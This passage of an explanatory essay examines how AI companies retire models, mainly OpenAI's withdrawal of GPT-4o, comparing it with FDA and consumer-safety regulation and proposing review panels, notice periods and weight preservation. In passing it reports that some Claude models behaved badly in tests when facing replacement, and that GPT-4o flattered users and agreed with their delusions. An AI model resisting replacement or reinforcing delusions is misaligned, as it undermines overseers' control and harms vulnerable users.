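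Two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped shipping it for patients who could not walk. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first, then paused them on 22 July. Families and patient groups objected, and on 28 July the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. By then the agency had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, so it is hard to say how much the families' pressure mattered.

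In November 2025 the FDA added its strongest type of warning to Elevidys and limited the approval to patients aged four and over who can walk, according to AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy* (2025). The agency also ordered a further safety study. Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, though *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) described its sales as declining. Sarepta planned to publish results by the end of 2026 on combining Elevidys with an immune-suppressing drug. BioSpace cited analysts who thought these results could persuade the FDA to allow the treatment again for patients who cannot walk.

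Two deaths could carry this much weight because acute liver failure is extremely rare in boys with Duchenne, and both boys' liver enzymes had risen sharply after the treatment. A few reports of harm or benefit are convincing if the outcome would almost never have happened without the treatment.

### Deramiocel

In 2026 the FDA was stricter about deramiocel, another Duchenne treatment, which consists of cells grown from donated hearts. Patients, families and doctors testified at a public meeting on 29 July, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Thank You for Raising Your Voices During the Deramiocel FDA Advisory Committee* (2026). The panel then voted 9 to 3 that the manufacturer, Capricor, had not provided substantial evidence that deramiocel worked against the heart disease Duchenne causes.

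Capricor's main trial of deramiocel had 106 participants. The effect on arm function was not statistically significant under the analysis that Capricor had planned in advance (范, 2026, *裘馨氏症細胞療法 FDA拒准上市*). It became significant only under a revised method. The FDA rejected deramiocel on 20 November and accused Capricor of changing the analysis afterwards and violating the rules on blinding, which keep patients and researchers from knowing who is on the placebo. The company stands by its data and says that deramiocel met the main goals of two trials (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy*). *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reported that the company was still disputing the FDA's account in December.

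Blinding matters because hope can affect a trial's results. If a family knows that a boy is getting the real treatment, they may encourage him to try harder when a researcher tests how high he can lift his arms. If the blinding fails, the trial can therefore have the same main weakness as testimony.

### What patients know that trials can miss

Patients can still tell a regulator things that a trial did not measure. The researchers in the Avastin trials did not record the symptoms that worsening cancer caused, and most of the women had few symptoms when they enrolled. So Genentech had no evidence that the drug made women feel better, but the trials had not really tested whether it did. If many women say they are in less pain, the next trial should measure pain.

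Patients also know what the alternatives are like. *Avastin Pits Breast Cancer Patients Against FDA Experts* (Salahi, 2011) reports that Priscilla Howard had taken Avastin for a little over two years when she testified. She told Fox Business that her only alternative was "hardcore chemo". A drug that doesn't prolong life can still be worth taking if it spares people a worse treatment. The trials could not show whether Avastin did this, because they compared chemotherapy plus Avastin with chemotherapy alone.

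Testimony can also help researchers choose what to measure. A trial that tested only walking would be of no use to a boy in a wheelchair, who may care most about still being able to feed himself. Since 2013 the FDA has held meetings on particular diseases at which patients describe their symptoms and what they want from treatment. These meetings are separate from decisions on individual drugs, so patients have less reason to fear losing a treatment if they admit its drawbacks. An AI company could similarly ask its users what they rely on before it plans to retire any model.

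Researchers can also test whether super-responders exist. In a *randomised withdrawal trial*, they recruit people who seem to be doing well on a drug and secretly switch a randomly chosen half to a placebo. If the drug helps these people, those who were switched will get worse sooner than those who stayed on it. The method suits conditions such as chronic pain, where patients can restart the drug and recover. It is much harder to justify for cancer or ALS, because patients may never regain what they lose.

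### Who pays patient groups

Most of the large American patient groups take money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, as the foundation behind alosetron's return did. Patient groups can also fund drug companies. The ALS Association put $2.2 million from the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 fundraising craze, into developing Relyvrio before it campaigned for the drug's approval.

The funding doesn't make a patient's story untrue, and the groups would say that they and the companies both want better treatments. But it can make the selection problem worse, because a company has good reason to help patients who did well travel to a hearing, and nobody has a similar reason to bring a patient's widower.

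The FDA mostly relies on disclosure. At its advisory meetings, the chair asks public speakers to disclose any financial ties to the company, such as paid travel, but they may decline and still speak. Voting panel members face much stricter rules, and a financial conflict can exclude them. American law requires drug companies to publish their payments to doctors but not to patient groups. In Europe, the industry's own code requires companies to publish both, and the European Medicines Agency requires the groups it works with to be open about their funding.

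Disclosure lets a panel know that a witness may be biased, but the panel still doesn't hear from the people who are absent. To include them, a regulator could contact a random sample of everyone who had taken the drug, or their families if they had died, and ask what happened. The answers still could not show what the drug had caused, but a company or campaign would no longer be able to choose the witnesses.

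Industry funding is unlikely to explain the testimony in favor of GPT-4o, since the model's defenders were campaigning against the company that made it. Some people who report harm have a financial interest because they are suing for damages. That is a good reason to check their claims against the chat logs, but it doesn't justify assuming they are lying.

### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

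Brandon Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, told the Journal that thousands of people were saying "I'm alive today because of this model", according to To Vima. Even if he is right about the number, it would not show that the model saves lives, because most people who come close to suicide survive.

Official estimates suggest about 3.8 million American adults made a suicide plan in 2022. About 49,000 people died by suicide that year, or roughly 1.3 deaths for every 100 adults who made a plan. Suppose 10,000 people who are planning suicide confide in a chatbot, and that 1.3% of them would die within a year without it.

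| What the chatbot does | Deaths within a year | Survivors who could credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 65 | 9,935 |
| Nothing | 130 | 9,870 |
| Raises the risk by half | 195 | 9,805 |

The number of survivors who might be grateful barely changes, although the chatbot saves 65 lives in the first case and causes 65 deaths in the last. We should therefore expect thousands of sincere reports whether a model prevents deaths, causes them or does neither. Some of the people who make them are probably right about their own case, but nobody can tell which from the reports alone.

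The same reasoning applies to harm. If the chatbot in this example had no effect, 130 people would still die after confiding in it, and some of their families would find the conversations and blame it. Comparing the Human Line Project's roughly 300 cases of delusion with thousands of reported rescues also wouldn't show that GPT-4o does ten times as much good as harm.

Chat logs are better evidence than memories for claims of both rescue and harm. If a log shows someone describing a plan and then agreeing during the conversation to call a friend, it supports a claim of rescue more strongly than that person's recollection a year later. A log in which the model discourages someone from calling a friend similarly supports a claim of harm. But even good logs can't show how often either happens.

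These reports do justify a study. A company that has already decided to retire the model could adapt the staggered switch described earlier, using the lottery to extend access so that no suicidal user loses the model early. Users who say they depend on it for their safety could volunteer, and a randomly chosen half would keep it for six more months. Both groups would have regular contact with a clinician, and an independent board could end the study early if one group was clearly doing worse.

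The researchers would compare how many people in each group needed hospital treatment for self-harm. This is a better measure than mood because everyone would know which model they had, and people angry at losing GPT-4o might rate their mood lower. If the rates were 7% and 5%, the study would need about 2,350 people per group, according to the formula used earlier for comparing crisis rates. That may be feasible if thousands of people do credit the model with keeping them alive.

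If the users who kept the model did better, the company would have a strong reason to restore access for people like them. If they did worse, it could retire the model with more confidence, even though many of them would still be sure it had helped. The researchers would also have to check death records for both groups, since a survey would again reach only the survivors.

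## Who makes the decision and under what rules

OpenAI retired GPT-4o under its own rules. A company that sells e-cigarettes or magnetic toys in the United States has less freedom, because government agencies can keep its products off the market using tests that Congress wrote. Both tests require the agencies to weigh the people who benefit from a product against the people it injures, and recent court cases show how well the tests work.

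### The public-health test for tobacco

The FDA judges a drug by whether it is safe and effective. No cigarette would meet that standard, so Congress used a public-health standard for tobacco instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* explains. Under a 2009 law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to consider the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. For e-cigarettes, it weighs the chance that smokers will give up cigarettes against the chance that other people, especially the young, will start using nicotine. The wording leaves a lot of room for judgement, and Lindblom (2020), in *What Is “Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health”*, noted that nobody had yet determined exactly what it meant.

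Flavoured e-cigarettes are a hard case because fruit flavours may help adults stop smoking but also appeal to teenagers. The FDA therefore wanted to know whether a flavoured product helped more smokers switch than a tobacco-flavoured one. In an invented example, a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette leads 1,000 smokers to switch and 100 teenagers to start. If a mango version also leads 1,000 smokers to switch but 500 teenagers to start, the mango flavour adds 400 young users without helping any more smokers switch. If it leads 3,000 smokers to switch, the FDA has to weigh 2,000 extra switchers against those 400 extra young users. Measuring a chatbot's excess harm requires the same kind of comparison.

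The FDA refused applications that lacked a randomised trial, a study following users over time, or other robust evidence, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2025). It has refused applications for more than 1.2 million flavoured products.

### Wages and White Lion, and what followed

Two companies that make flavoured liquids argued that the FDA had misled them about the evidence it would accept, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* that the FDA's refusals were not arbitrary. But the FDA had never considered the companies' marketing plans, which were meant to keep new users away. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the justices sent the case back because the lower court had used the wrong standard to decide whether this omission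 mattered.

According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the justices also held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". By that standard, GPT-4o's users would have had little ground for complaint if they had only guessed that OpenAI would keep the model, but Altman had promised them notice, which gave them a firmer claim.

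The Supreme Court left open whether the FDA should have consulted the public before it began requiring these comparisons. On 19 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled in *NicQuid v. FDA* that it should have. The companies' lawyers explain the ruling in Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026). The judges found that FDA staff had to refuse any application without a comparison, whatever else it contained. The requirement therefore worked as a binding rule, and an agency must publish such a rule in draft and consider comments before adopting it. The court cancelled the refusals but did not authorise any products or reject comparing flavours. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the court told the FDA to "rethink the rule", adopt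 it properly or find another lawful route, and that appeals courts now disagree on the issue.

By then the FDA had loosened its approach. On 5 May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol for the first time. Users of these products, made by Glas, must prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with their phone. The device stops working when it is separated from the phone, and an app occasionally checks that the registered person is using it. If teenagers can't use a product, much of the harm disappears, so a smaller benefit to adults can justify selling it. In August the FDA also authorised a new Juul device with age verification (CBS News, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*, 2026). OpenAI could use an ID check to keep minors away from a risky model, but the check would not identify the adults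 most likely to become deluded.

The Glas decision was hard to defend on the evidence the FDA published. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that smokers using the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than those using a tobacco flavour. The agency posted its six-page memo explaining the decision more than a month late, and the memo omitted the number of smokers in the study. Its memo on Juul's menthol products a year earlier was more than 90 pages long. FDA scientists had approved several Glas flavours in February, but a senior official blocked them.

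Three days after authorising Glas, the FDA announced that it generally would not prioritise action against certain unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while it reviewed them. Richardson's *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (2026) criticises the agency for not asking for public comment first. The announcement surprised senior officials in the FDA's tobacco centre, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Health groups sued in July, and a maker of flavoured liquids has asked to join the case to defend the policy, Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports.

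A legal test doesn't guarantee careful decisions. But outsiders could compare the two memos and see how little evidence the FDA had for the new flavours, and the health groups could accuse the agency of breaking the law. GPT-4o's users had no such memos to compare and no such law to invoke.

### The magnet rule

Sets of small, powerful magnets went on sale in the United States around 2009, mostly as desk toys for adults. If a child swallows two of them, they can clamp together through the wall of the intestine and cut off its blood supply. In 2014 the Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that magnets small enough to swallow could have only about a tenth of the usual strength.

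Before the Commission can issue a rule like this, it has to make findings on:

- how serious the injuries are and how likely they are to happen;
- how many products the rule would affect;
- the public's need for the product, and how the rule would change its usefulness, cost and availability;
- ways to reduce the injuries with less disruption to business.

The Commission must then conclude that the rule is reasonably necessary and in the public interest, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would reduce the risk enough.

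Zen Magnets, the only company still importing and selling the sets, challenged the rule. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), two of three Tenth Circuit judges found the Commission's findings inadequate. The Commission had estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, based on 86 emergency room reports. Only nine of those definitely involved the magnets in question, and the other 77 "possibly" did. The Commission had also used data only up to June 2012, just before ten of the thirteen leading sellers agreed to stop selling the sets. Incidents reported directly to the Commission then fell from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and two in 2014, and the Commission did not explain why it still needed a new rule.

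The judges also objected that the Commission had ignored some of the people who would lose the magnets. A high school biology teacher used them to explain proteins, and a physicist used them in experiments. The Commission had described what buyers would lose as "some unknown quantity of lost utility", without asking how common these uses were or whether another product would work instead.

A decision to withdraw GPT-4o could have had similar faults. Many reports of harm don't establish which model was responsible, and reports from before autumn 2025 predate the rerouting of sensitive messages. A company that considered only users in love with the chatbot would also overlook those who needed it for work or because of a disability.

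The dissenting judge thought the Commission had enough evidence, according to Christophi in Courthouse News. Later figures suggest he was right about the danger, since cases of children swallowing magnets surged after the court struck down the rule. The majority had not said the magnets were safe, but it made the Commission start again, and more children were hurt in the meantime. Demanding better evidence can therefore do harm when a product is dangerous.

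The Commission's second attempt, in 2022, was much more careful. It counted only injuries it could clearly link to the magnets, more than 700 a year, and put their cost at $51.8 million. It left another $167.9 million, from less certain cases, out of the main calculation. The rule exempted magnets sold only to educators, researchers and other professionals for their work. The Commission also asked the public what the magnets were worth to buyers. When nobody supplied figures, it tried a range of assumptions that put the rule's cost between $2 million and $35 million. Even at $35 million, the rule would be worthwhile if it prevented 68% of the injury costs the Commission had counted.

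The Tenth Circuit upheld this rule in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). The judges accepted the Commission's imperfect data because it had acknowledged the gaps and the benefits exceeded the costs under every assumption it tried. Hobby groups objected that the rule did not exempt individuals who wanted magnets for their own study. The judges replied that the Commission had included such uses in its estimate of the cost to consumers. These individuals were in a similar position to GPT-4o's attached users. The law required the Commission to consider their loss, but not to let them keep the product.

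### What the two systems share

Both agencies must apply a published test, and judges can check whether they did. The table compares their decisions with OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o.

| Feature | Tobacco | Magnets | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated test | Protection of public health | Injuries, the public's need, and costs | Altman said OpenAI would watch usage, but gave no threshold |
| Public record | Memos on authorised products, sometimes late | Injury data and cost estimates | One usage figure |
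| Hearing for those affected | Public comment on binding rules | Written comments, and a public hearing for the 2014 rule | A question session at which Altman skipped some questions |
| Written reasons | Yes, of very uneven quality | Yes, including why weaker measures would fail | An announcement that left out harm |
| Outside review | Federal courts | Federal courts | None for the retirement itself, though people who say they were harmed can sue |

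Drug regulators go further by letting patients testify at hearings about a particular drug. In the posts that Wu collected, demands for an explanation or accountability slightly outnumbered demands for access, so written reasons might have satisfied some of GPT-4o's defenders even if they lost the model.

But these laws limit what companies may sell but do not require them to keep selling anything. The biology teacher's needs counted in court because Zen Magnets wanted to keep selling and the government wanted to stop it. GPT-4o's users were opposing the seller, as the alosetron patients were after the manufacturer declined to sell the drug under restrictions. A similar law for chatbots could force OpenAI to remove a dangerous model or prevent a regulator from banning a useful one on poor evidence, but it could not stop OpenAI from retiring a model that people loved.

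### How OpenAI decides

Subscriptions gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep GPT-4o, while lawsuits gave it a reason to remove the model. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue jumped 22% on the day the company announced GPT-4o. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the people suing, said in the Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima that the company knew its chatbot was killing people and should have acted faster.

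These pressures do not simply cancel out and leave the company neutral, because neither matches what users gain or lose. In the earlier example, 300,000 attached users would together lose $86.4 million a year without GPT-4o. If only a tenth of them cancelled their $20 subscriptions, the company would lose $7.2 million, about a twelfth of the users' loss. Legal costs can be just as far from the real harm:

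| | 60 extra crises a year | 600 extra crises a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, at $250,000 per crisis | $15 million | $150 million |
| Successful claims | 6, at $2 million each | 6, at $1 million each |
| Cost to the company | $12 million | $6 million |
| Better for everyone affected, taken together | Keep | Withdraw |
| Better for the company | Withdraw | Keep |

The table's figures are invented, and it leaves out running costs and damage to the company's reputation. It shows that a company following its own interests could withdraw a model that is beneficial on balance and keep a harmful one.

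Some people at OpenAI also had strong views about the model. At the launch of GPT-5, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." Users could reasonably doubt that the company would give their side a proper hearing, although one employee's remark doesn't show that the decision was unfair.

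In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already said that the council would advise on product and policy decisions but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". Consulting the council on how to support attached users through a model's retirement is useful, but whether to retire the model is a separate decision.

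The company also reviews new models before release, and after the sycophantic update of April 2025 it promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour. In its account of GPT-4o's retirement, the Journal describes internal meetings about why the model should be retired and staff working out how to announce the decision respectfully, but it mentions no review in which anyone had to argue for keeping the model.

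A launch review could fill part of this gap, because a new model often replaces an old one. In August 2025, reviewers could have asked whether GPT-5 was safe for the people who would be moved to it from GPT-4o. A review of GPT-5 alone might have missed that the free version handled psychotic messages worse than GPT-4o did, since a model can be acceptable for most people and still be a bad replacement for some.

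### The case for leaving it to the company

The company knows far more about its models than any outsider and can act much faster. OpenAI began removing the April 2025 update three days after it reached all users. By contrast, the Commission started work on its first magnet rule in 2012, and the courts upheld the second in 2025. GPT-4o spent less than two years in ChatGPT, so at the Commission's pace, a decision on whether to keep it would have come far too late to be useful.

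Approval in advance can be slow too. In a lawsuit against the FDA, the tobacco company Altria (2026) complains of a backlog of millions of applications and of decisions made long after the 180-day legal deadline. Altria has an interest in making the agency look bad. Courts have not been much faster. In *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to an FDA order in a case that began in 2021.

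It would also be strange to make a company run a model it believed was dangerous. Its engineers would have to maintain the model, and its lawyers would presumably argue that whoever gave the order was responsible for any deaths. Government reviewers face pressures too, as the Glas case shows.

These are good reasons not to give an agency control over every retirement, but weaker reasons for letting a company decide without explaining itself. OpenAI can collect usage figures and test results quickly, so it can publish them quickly. If a model is causing serious harm, OpenAI can withdraw it first and publish the evidence a few weeks later.

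### Review without taking over the decision

Courts can check a decision without making it themselves. In the first magnet case, the judges could decide only whether the Commission had considered what the law required and had enough evidence for its conclusions. They could not reweigh the evidence or substitute their own judgement. They found that the Commission had fallen short and sent the rule back.

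An outside panel could do something similar for chatbots in weeks. It might include a psychiatrist, a statistician, someone who represents attached users and someone who represents people the model has harmed. The process could work like this:

1. The company publishes the test it is using, how many people would lose the model, its estimates of their loss and of the excess harm, and the milder options it considered.
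2. Users, families and researchers send in evidence.
3. The panel checks whether the company has left out anything important, and can see confidential data if necessary.
4. If the reasons are inadequate, the panel sends the decision back once. The company then decides and answers the panel's objections in public.

A panel reviewing GPT-4o's retirement would probably have asked how many people with access to the model chose it, why the announcement did not mention harm, and whether regular users could have kept it with closer monitoring. OpenAI might still have retired the model, but it would have had to give better reasons than a usage share of 0.1%.

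The panel would need to be independent to be worth having. If OpenAI chose and paid the members, they would have little more freedom than the well-being council. Several AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a university or public body could appoint the members. To keep costs down, the panel could review only models with at least 100,000 regular users or credible reports of serious harm.

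A company that can ignore the panel will sometimes do so. This is tolerable when the company wants to retire a model, because ordering it to keep the model running has the problems already described. It is much less acceptable when the company wants to keep a model that is killing people. A government regulator should be able to order such a model removed, with findings like those in the magnet case and a right of appeal. Attached users would then have to rely mainly on the company's promises and public pressure.

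### A randomly selected panel of users

Wu argues that decisions about a model's lifecycle should take users' experience into account. Instead of relying on protests, a company could invite a random sample of users to hear from attached users, families who report harm, clinicians and engineers, and then recommend what to do. The members would have more time to consider the evidence than survey respondents do, and random selection would prevent a campaign from filling the group with its supporters.

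A small random panel would usually leave out the people with the most at stake. If 0.1% of users choose GPT-4o on a given day, a panel of 100 has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. The company could reserve 30 seats for attached users and 30 for people who say a chatbot harmed them or a relative. But if the panel voted on whether to keep the model, the result would depend heavily on how many seats each group had.

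A randomly chosen panel can also, by chance, decide differently from how most users would. If 60% of users would favour restricted access after hearing all the evidence, a panel of 25 would still have about a 15% chance of voting against it. With 101 people the chance falls to about 2%, but a larger panel costs more and gives each person less time to speak.

Users also can't estimate how many psychotic episodes a model causes, so a panel should leave that to people with the data. It could do more good on questions that data can't answer, such as whether a preference for flattery should count, or how many people's grief would justify a small risk of death. The company could put these questions to a panel once a year, without naming a model, and publish the answers as part of its test. The panel would include members of the public who don't use chatbots, since they can be victims too. Panel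 members wouldn't know whether the next model to be retired was one they loved, and the company would find it harder to choose a rule that suited a decision it had already made.

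## Notice, replacement and preservation when a model is retired

A company that has decided to end access to a model can still do a lot to reduce what attached users lose. The table shows how each measure affects the everyday benefit, the grief and the disruption of work described earlier.

| Measure | Everyday benefit | Grief | Disrupted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Delays the loss | Allows a goodbye | Gives time to adapt |
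| Successor tuned to the old style | Replaces some of it | Little help to people who think their companion was the old model | Leaves less to relearn |
| Export of conversations and settings | Helps only with a suitable new model | Provides a keepsake, but may encourage endless rebuilding | Saves starting from nothing |
| Continued API access | Keeps it for people with the skills or a suitable app | Postpones it | Keeps existing software running |
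| Preserved weights | Nothing now, but the model could return | May comfort people or keep them waiting | Nothing now |
| Released weights | Keeps it for people who can run or rent the model | Avoids it for those people | Keeps the old process running |

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

### How much notice companies give

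OpenAI gives programmers much more warning than it gives ChatGPT users. Its API policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance requires a faster closure. The table shows how much notice it has given in practice. One of the API dates comes from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), and the last ChatGPT date comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

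| What ends | Announced | Access ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 30 days |
| First version of GPT-4o in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
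| Remaining text versions of GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

The final API closure comes with half the notice that OpenAI's policy promises, and OpenAI gave no reason, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out. Concern about GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable people is an unlikely explanation, because the same announcement covers three other models.

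OpenAI will also remove ChatGPT's two older voice modes, Standard and Advanced, on 11 December 2026. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports that the company said nearly everyone already used the newer Live mode, and that a small group of users protested on Reddit and X.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models in its API. It gave just over six months for Claude Opus 3, whose retirement it announced in June 2025, but each retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come 60 to 62 days later, about the minimum. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. Before building anything around a model, people can check this date to see how long they can rely on it, which even a long notice period doesn't allow.

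The right notice period depends on why the company is retiring the model. Under the middle assumptions in the earlier break-even table, keeping GPT-4o costs about $7 a month per attached user, including the harm it does. Extending notice from two weeks to three months would therefore cost about $18 per user, while the extra time would be worth $60 to someone who values the model at $24 a month. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the extension would cost about $230 per user, and a quick closure would be better. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to give the "plenty of notice" it promised. A company that thinks a model is too dangerous for long notice can answer such a complaint only by publishing its evidence of harm.

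### A successor in the old style

In the invented survey, a successor tuned to GPT-4o's style reduced the loss from $24 a month to $10. Such a successor may be the most valuable measure for people who have lost an everyday benefit, since longer notice does not replace what the model did for them.

OpenAI tried to provide a substitute for GPT-4o. ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, and on 22 January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But OpenAI's release notes show that a substitute can change quickly. On 10 February, three days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, the company updated GPT-5.2 Instant again to make it "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI had cited the improved personality of two models, including GPT-5.1, as a reason to retire GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had chosen it as a replacement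 had to switch again 26 days after losing GPT-4o.

If a company justifies retiring a model by pointing to its successor, it should say how long it will keep the successor available and its style unchanged. It could also test how closely the two models resemble each other by letting volunteers continue some of their old conversations with either one, without knowing which was replying. A very close match might be undesirable if it included the old model's tendency to agree with users' delusions.

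Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to compare models as soon as a retirement is announced. It also suggests asking Claude to review the conversations they liked best and write instructions for itself based on them. Anthropic acknowledges that these strategies can only partly reproduce a particular model.

### Exporting conversations and settings

Instructions like these are one reason to give users a complete export of their conversations, saved memories and custom settings. A novelist can use it to show a new model how they like to work. Someone who is grieving may want to keep a record.

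Exports can also make it harder for users to let go. *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes people who used chat logs, character descriptions and memory files to transfer a companion's "essence" to another service. One had partly succeeded on Google's Gemini. Another kept loading old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called the repeated pain an addiction.

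These are individual posts and don't justify withholding people's own records. A company could give everyone the export and explain plainly what the export can and cannot recreate. Someone who understands that a new model will imitate the old one imperfectly may be less likely to treat each failure as a technical problem to solve.

### What API access preserved

Access through the API, which seemed the best protection for people who needed GPT-4o itself, did not preserve the version they had been using in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to turn ChatGPT's improved GPT-4o into a dated version, which programmers could keep using unchanged, but Wu found that it still had not done so by August 2026. People who rebuilt a companion on the November 2024 version after February 2026 were therefore using an older model than the one they had lost.

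Even that version will shut down in January 2027. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which Digital Matters describes as cheaper per unit of text. But Luna is hardly an equivalent for people who valued GPT-4o's quick, informal manner, because by default it works through problems before answering, which can slow replies and break older software.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after it is retired by paying for dedicated computing capacity. It directs them to its sales team, so this option suits businesses better than individuals. Users could try to share the cost. At an invented price of $1 million a year, 5,000 people would each pay $200 a year. The group would not need the model's weights, but OpenAI would have to agree, and somebody would have to run the service and take responsibility for its safety.

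### Preserving the weights

Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. GPT-4o has between 200 billion and 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to a guess in one petition. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the files secure would cost more than the drive, but far less than serving the model to the public.

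Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Only one of its four concerns about retiring models was the loss to users who value them. The others were missed research opportunities, the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally, and safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when facing replacement.

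Anthropic also interviews a model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to particular ones, and Anthropic then published advice on adapting to a new model. The company does not promise to follow a model's preferences.

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026 but kept in its app for all paying users. Researchers and others can request API access, which the company says it will grant liberally. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many people inside and outside the company loved the model. The company makes no similar promise for other models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. This is the closest existing example of the legacy access that GPT-4o's users wanted,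 but it also shows how much such access can depend on whether a company's own staff are fond of a model.

Preserving a model's weights lets the company reverse a mistaken retirement, though it does nothing for users straight away. If a study later found that GPT-4o had protected some people from suicide, OpenAI could restore access for them only if it still had the model. Researchers could also use the weights to investigate past harm.

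A GPT-4o user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asks only whether the company keeps retired weights or deletes them. OpenAI could answer in a sentence without committing itself to anything else. If it promises to preserve the model, it should be equally clear about access, because people who think a loss is reversible may keep waiting. Saying "We will keep the weights, but have no plans to offer the model again" is less likely to raise false hope than saying nothing.

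### The proposal to release GPT-4o's weights

On 7 October 2026, an X user called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive. According to 量子位, the proposal asks for the finished model without its training data, training methods or internal tools, which BlueBeba compared to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. OpenAI would not have to keep running the model. BlueBeba accused the company of retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating it as valuable enough to lock away forever.

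The campaign had already made similar requests. In February, *Save GPT-4o* asked for the weights under a licence for non-commercial research. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version under a much less restrictive licence. Failing that, it asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the model. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded, and that only 472 people had signed the February petition, while 23,930 had signed one to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The second petition was much older, but the gap suggests that most supporters wanted the familiar app more than a file they would have to run themselves.

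The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. If OpenAI learns that a model in its app endangers people, it can change the model, reroute conversations or shut the model down. It could do none of this with copies on other people's computers. Even a coalition defending open models acknowledged, in a letter that AskFuzz summarises, that developers lose control after release and that modified versions may be hard to trace.

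The July coalition replied that OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had rated it a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. That is a reasonable answer to fears that criminals would use the model to build weapons, but the ratings did not cover the harm that worried people about GPT-4o. The same report rated the model's text a borderline medium risk for persuasion, which is closer to that harm. The report also assessed a 2024 model, but the coalition wants the March 2025 version, which the Journal described as still sycophantic.

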